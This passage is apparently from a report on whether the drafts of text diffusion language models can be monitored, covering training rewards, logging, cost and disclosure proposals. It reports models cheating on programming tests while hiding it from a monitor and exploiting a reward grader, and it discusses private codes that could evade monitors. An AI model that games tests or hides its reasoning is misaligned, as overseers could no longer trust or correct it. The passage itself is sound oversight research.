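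With 128-token responses, accuracy on Countdown rose to 51.6%, compared with 33.2% for training on answers alone. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same for both at this length. On competition mathematics, the method improved accuracy at one length and slightly reduced it at two others.

The drafts also changed. At each step, Xie and colleagues filled all the remaining masks in one pass to see what the model would have answered. The table gives the percentage of these early answers that were right.

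| Step, out of 64 | Countdown, answer reward only | Countdown, with process reward | GSM8K, answer reward only | GSM8K, with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| 32 | 6.6 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 30.9 |
| 48 | 19.5 | 37.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| 64 | 33.2 | 51.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

This looks good for oversight, since training rewards a draft only if the model can use it. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge whether a person could reach the final answer by following the written reasoning, and the newly trained model's reasoning passed this test much more often.

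The reward may fail to keep drafts informative in two ways, though both are inferences rather than findings. It measures whether a draft helps the model, so an equally helpful draft in a private code would score as well as one in plain English. A draft that contains only the right answer would also score well, because it will usually lead to the right final answer, so the reward could teach a model to answer first and fill in the reasoning later. This could also explain the rise in early accuracy. GPT-5's verdicts don't rule it out, because reasoning added after the answer can still be easy to follow.

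Rewarding drafts for looking like good reasoning could be worse. Xie and colleagues tried using scores from a separate model that grades reasoning as the reward. On competition mathematics, the scores rose steadily during training while accuracy fell, so the model had apparently learned to exploit the grader.

Developers are still moving towards training on drafts. *Back on Track* (2026) scores the predicted draft at every denoising step, and *DTCA* (2026) is designed to assign credit to individual steps and tokens. If such methods become standard, training will act directly on the predicted drafts that a monitor would read. Whether that makes them clearer or more misleading probably depends on what the reward measures.

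### Training a model to be monitorable

Developers could also train for monitorability itself. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this with autoregressive models. Their objective makes the reasoning Z as informative as possible about the output O, beyond what the prompt X already reveals:

I(O; Z given X)

In practice, they sample several responses to a prompt and check how much more likely each output is under its own reasoning than under the average of all the sampled reasoning:

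reward = [ln P(output given its own reasoning) − ln(average of P(output given each sampled reasoning))] / (length of the output)

Suppose there are four samples, and a one-token output has a probability of 80% under its own reasoning and 10% under the reasoning from each of the other three. The average over all four is 27.5%, so the reward is ln(0.80 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely under all four, the reward would be zero, because its own reasoning would make it no more likely than the others' reasoning does.

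A model could increase this reward by inventing a code, for instance by starting its reasoning with a certain word whenever it planned to cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from giving old words new meanings. They also concentrate the training on the least informative responses. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

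The hardest test started with a model trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Responses that cheat | Responses that really solve the task | Cheating the monitor catches | Honest work it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide cheating | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| After training, without the penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
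| After training, with the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of responses to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. The version without the penalty scores better on the product of the two rates that Engels and colleagues used (0.44 against 0.36), but it wrongly flags a fifth of honest work. An overseer will care more about those false alarms if cheating is rare in practice.

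The method also partly reversed a smaller loss of monitorability. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its monitorability on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Their objective recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

Nobody seems to have tried this on a text diffusion model. It looks feasible when DiffusionGemma reasons over many blocks and answers in a later one, because the reasoning and the output are separate texts. The main obstacle is that the reward includes a probability, which an autoregressive model computes as a product over tokens. A diffusion model has no equivalent, and Xie and colleagues note that current training methods get around this by treating tokens as independent.

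The idea does not apply well within a single block, because the reasoning and the answer influence each other and neither is simply the input to the other. If a developer treated the early drafts as the reasoning and the finished block as the output, the easiest way to make an early draft informative about the finished block would be to make it resemble the finished block. Training would then reward early answers again, and the drafts would not show where those answers came from.

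### Larger canvases and fewer steps

DiffusionGemma's 256-position canvas limits what the model can do out of the reader's sight. A typical AIME response of 6,400 tokens takes 25 blocks, and only finished text passes from one block to the next. With a canvas of 2,048 positions, the same response would take four blocks. With 8,192, it would fit into one, and the chain of thought could reach the answer without passing through any finished text. The favourable monitoring results come from responses that ran over many canvases, so they provide the least evidence about models with larger canvases.

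A larger canvas isn't always worse, since LLaDA wrote hardly any of its reasoning after the answer once it had 1,024 positions. But that experiment used short problems. A long problem would require complex reasoning, and a large canvas would give the model room to do it within one block.

Cutting the number of steps also has mixed effects. With fewer steps, a model does less serial computation within a block, so it could hide less. But it also produces fewer drafts, with more changes from one to the next. When 256 tokens settle over 14 steps, about 18 settle in each step. Over four steps, 64 would settle in each, enough for a whole argument to appear at once.

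Early stopping is one way to save steps. *Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) commits a token as soon as it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. For Dream, the threshold is a ratio of 90 to 1, lower next to positions already filled. This made Dream 5.5 times as fast on GSM8K, where its score fell from 81.1 to 78.8, and 19.6 times as fast on HumanEval, where its score barely fell. If the speedup comes entirely from skipped steps, HumanEval runs leave about one draft for every twenty they left before.

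The missing drafts would mostly have been repetitive. Kohut and colleagues prove that once a token leads by 90 to 1, the chance that the runner-up ever overtakes it is at most

2 / (1 + 90) ≈ 2.2%

provided that the model's probabilities are accurate and that one of the two tokens is the right one. Over 256 positions, however, this still allows for up to 5.6 reversals. In a check on 500 GSM8K questions, early stopping changed the final answer in 12.6% of cases, although accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. The late steps were therefore still changing a fair number of answers, which an overseer might have wanted to see. Prophet, the rule that fills all remaining masks at once, lost 12.5 points with Dream on GSM8K in the same comparison, although its own developers had found almost no loss.

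### Starting from an autoregressive model

Dream and DiffusionGemma both began as autoregressive models, which may help explain why Dream rarely writes its reasoning after its answer and why many of the probes built for Gemma 4 also work on DiffusionGemma. A model trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, also learns from human text, so it still tends to use words in their ordinary sense. But it doesn't learn to write from left to right, and there is no well-studied related model whose tools an overseer can reuse.

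Further training could gradually erase that inheritance. To find out how much the inheritance matters, someone would have to train two diffusion models on the same data, one from scratch and one starting from an autoregressive model, and then give both a large amount of reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, it is unsafe to assume that a diffusion model trained from scratch would be as easy to monitor as DiffusionGemma.

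What a model passes between steps can also undo the other precautions. Soft-masked and continuous models pass along information that their written drafts may omit, whatever the canvas size.

### Getting hold of the drafts

A monitor can only read drafts that someone has saved. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, releases nothing while DiffusionGemma is denoising, then releases all 256 tokens at once. According to the vLLM and Google DeepMind teams, vLLM keeps the canvas and the self-conditioning probabilities in the graphics chip's memory and updates them in place. So by default, each draft overwrites the previous one, and neither the user nor the company running the model has a log.

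Adding a log of the intermediate drafts shouldn't be difficult. The sampler already records the model's top guess at every position in each step, because it needs to check whether the guesses have stopped changing. Anyone who runs the open weights can save that record. Outsiders can't add a log to a closed model such as Mercury, so they would have to rely on whatever Inception chose to give them.

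With block-by-block release, a monitor could check each block before anyone sees it or any software acts on it. But on an H200 chip, DiffusionGemma writes up to 1,288 tokens per second, or one block every 0.2 seconds. A monitor that takes a second per block would cancel out most of the speed for which people choose the model. An operator might therefore check only the blocks that run code or send messages before releasing them, and check the rest afterwards.

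### The cost of reading them

Engels and colleagues point out that including the guesses from every denoising step would make a monitor's prompts much longer and more expensive. For a 256-token block that takes 14 steps, the top guesses come to 256 × 14 = 3,584 tokens. Including eight candidates at each position raises the total to 28,672, and listing their probabilities would add more.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens per block | Compared with the finished text |
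|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 256 | 1 |
| Top guess at every position and step | 3,584 | 14 |
| Eight candidates at every position and step | 28,672 | 112 |
| Finished text and every earlier top guess that the model replaced | 2,304 | 9 |
| Finished text and 50 strong guesses that are missing from it | 456 | 1.8 |

The last two rows assume that the top guess at each position changes twice on average, and that each log entry takes four tokens, for the position, the step, the old guess and its probability. Nobody has published how often DiffusionGemma's top guesses change. At four tokens per entry, a log of changes is shorter than the full series of top guesses if there are fewer than about three changes per position. In the first few steps, when almost every position is unsettled, printing the whole draft might take fewer tokens than logging the changes.

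A typical AIME problem takes about 390 passes through the network, so the log of the top eight candidates would contain about 800,000 tokens, compared with 6,400 for the finished response. Keeping only candidates with a probability of at least 3% would make the log much shorter, because most positions have just one such candidate in the later steps. The evidence for this filter is also better than the evidence for keeping the top eight.

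A monitor could also read drafts only when there is a reason to. If it read the finished text of every block and the eight-candidate log for 5% of them, it would read on average 1 + 0.05 × 112, or 6.6 times as much as it would by reading the finished text alone. If it chose that 5% only from blocks whose finished text looks suspicious, it would miss the cases in which drafts could help most, where the finished text looks harmless. Some of the selection should therefore be random, or should depend on signals such as an answer that changes late.

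Instead of storing the drafts, an operator might be able to save the random seed and regenerate them later, because the same prompt, weights and random numbers should produce the same drafts. This works only if the software reproduces its arithmetic exactly, which is hard to guarantee when a server processes many requests together. The operator would need to test this method before relying on it in an investigation.

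Showing drafts to users would put pressure on developers to clean them up, since a draft may briefly contain something offensive or false that the model then removes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, raises the same concern about models' internal reasoning in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It declines to recommend that companies publish this reasoning, because doing so could push them to clean it up for the public. Giving auditors, but not the public, access to drafts would avoid some of this pressure.

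### Audits of new architectures

Engels and colleagues hope that developers will run a similar audit whenever they release a model that does more of its reasoning in hidden states. Much of the work, including calculating opaque serial depth and testing monitorability, is easy to reuse for new models.

However, an audit at release describes the model only as it was on that day, and a developer could later train it further or raise the number of steps. The tests may also miss concealment, which matters most, since none of the usable datasets in the Gemma 4 comparison gave the model a reason to hide anything. Google DeepMind was also assessing its own model. The open weights let others check the work, as the team behind the letter-shift experiment did, but nobody outside the company could do that with a closed model.

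### Disclosure by companies

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks more of companies. It has three parts:

- Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture.
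- They would share their evidence on monitorability, and outside experts would review it about every six months and run their own experiments. Some tests would train a model to carry out a hidden task without revealing it in its chain of thought.
- They would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

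Redwood accepts that companies would share some intellectual property under its proposal, but thinks the public interest justifies it. The proposal limits what they would reveal. For example, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's without describing the design.

Depth is an especially awkward measure for text diffusion models. Redwood's rule ranks DiffusionGemma as deeper than LLaDA, regardless of which model's drafts are easier to read. Training a model with DCoLT would also leave its measured depth almost unchanged, however much the training changed its drafts. Redwood says that depth can't replace tests of monitorability, so the second part of the proposal matters more for these models than the first.

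The proposal would probably not cover today's diffusion models. It applies to models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, and DiffusionGemma and Mercury compete with smaller models. This threshold sensibly limits the burden on companies, but it means the public might learn about a risky diffusion design only after a company had scaled it up.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, asks developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and to report whether the text is natural, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect problems, and how much "uplift" monitors get, presumably from reading the reasoning. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one of these four measures. The developer of a diffusion model could report uplift separately for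 the finished reasoning and for the drafts.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and, all else being equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work. It adds that other considerations may override this advice, so a company could choose a faster, less readable design and still be following the Forum's advice.

A firmer commitment would require models to reach a set score, but that gives companies a reason to train for the test. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words) expects required scores to invite gaming and disputes, and would rather have companies commit to being open about the monitorability of the models they use internally. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, training without the penalty on changed meanings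 made the monitor catch more cheating but also flag far more honest work. A company that reported only its detection rate could therefore make a poor monitor look good.
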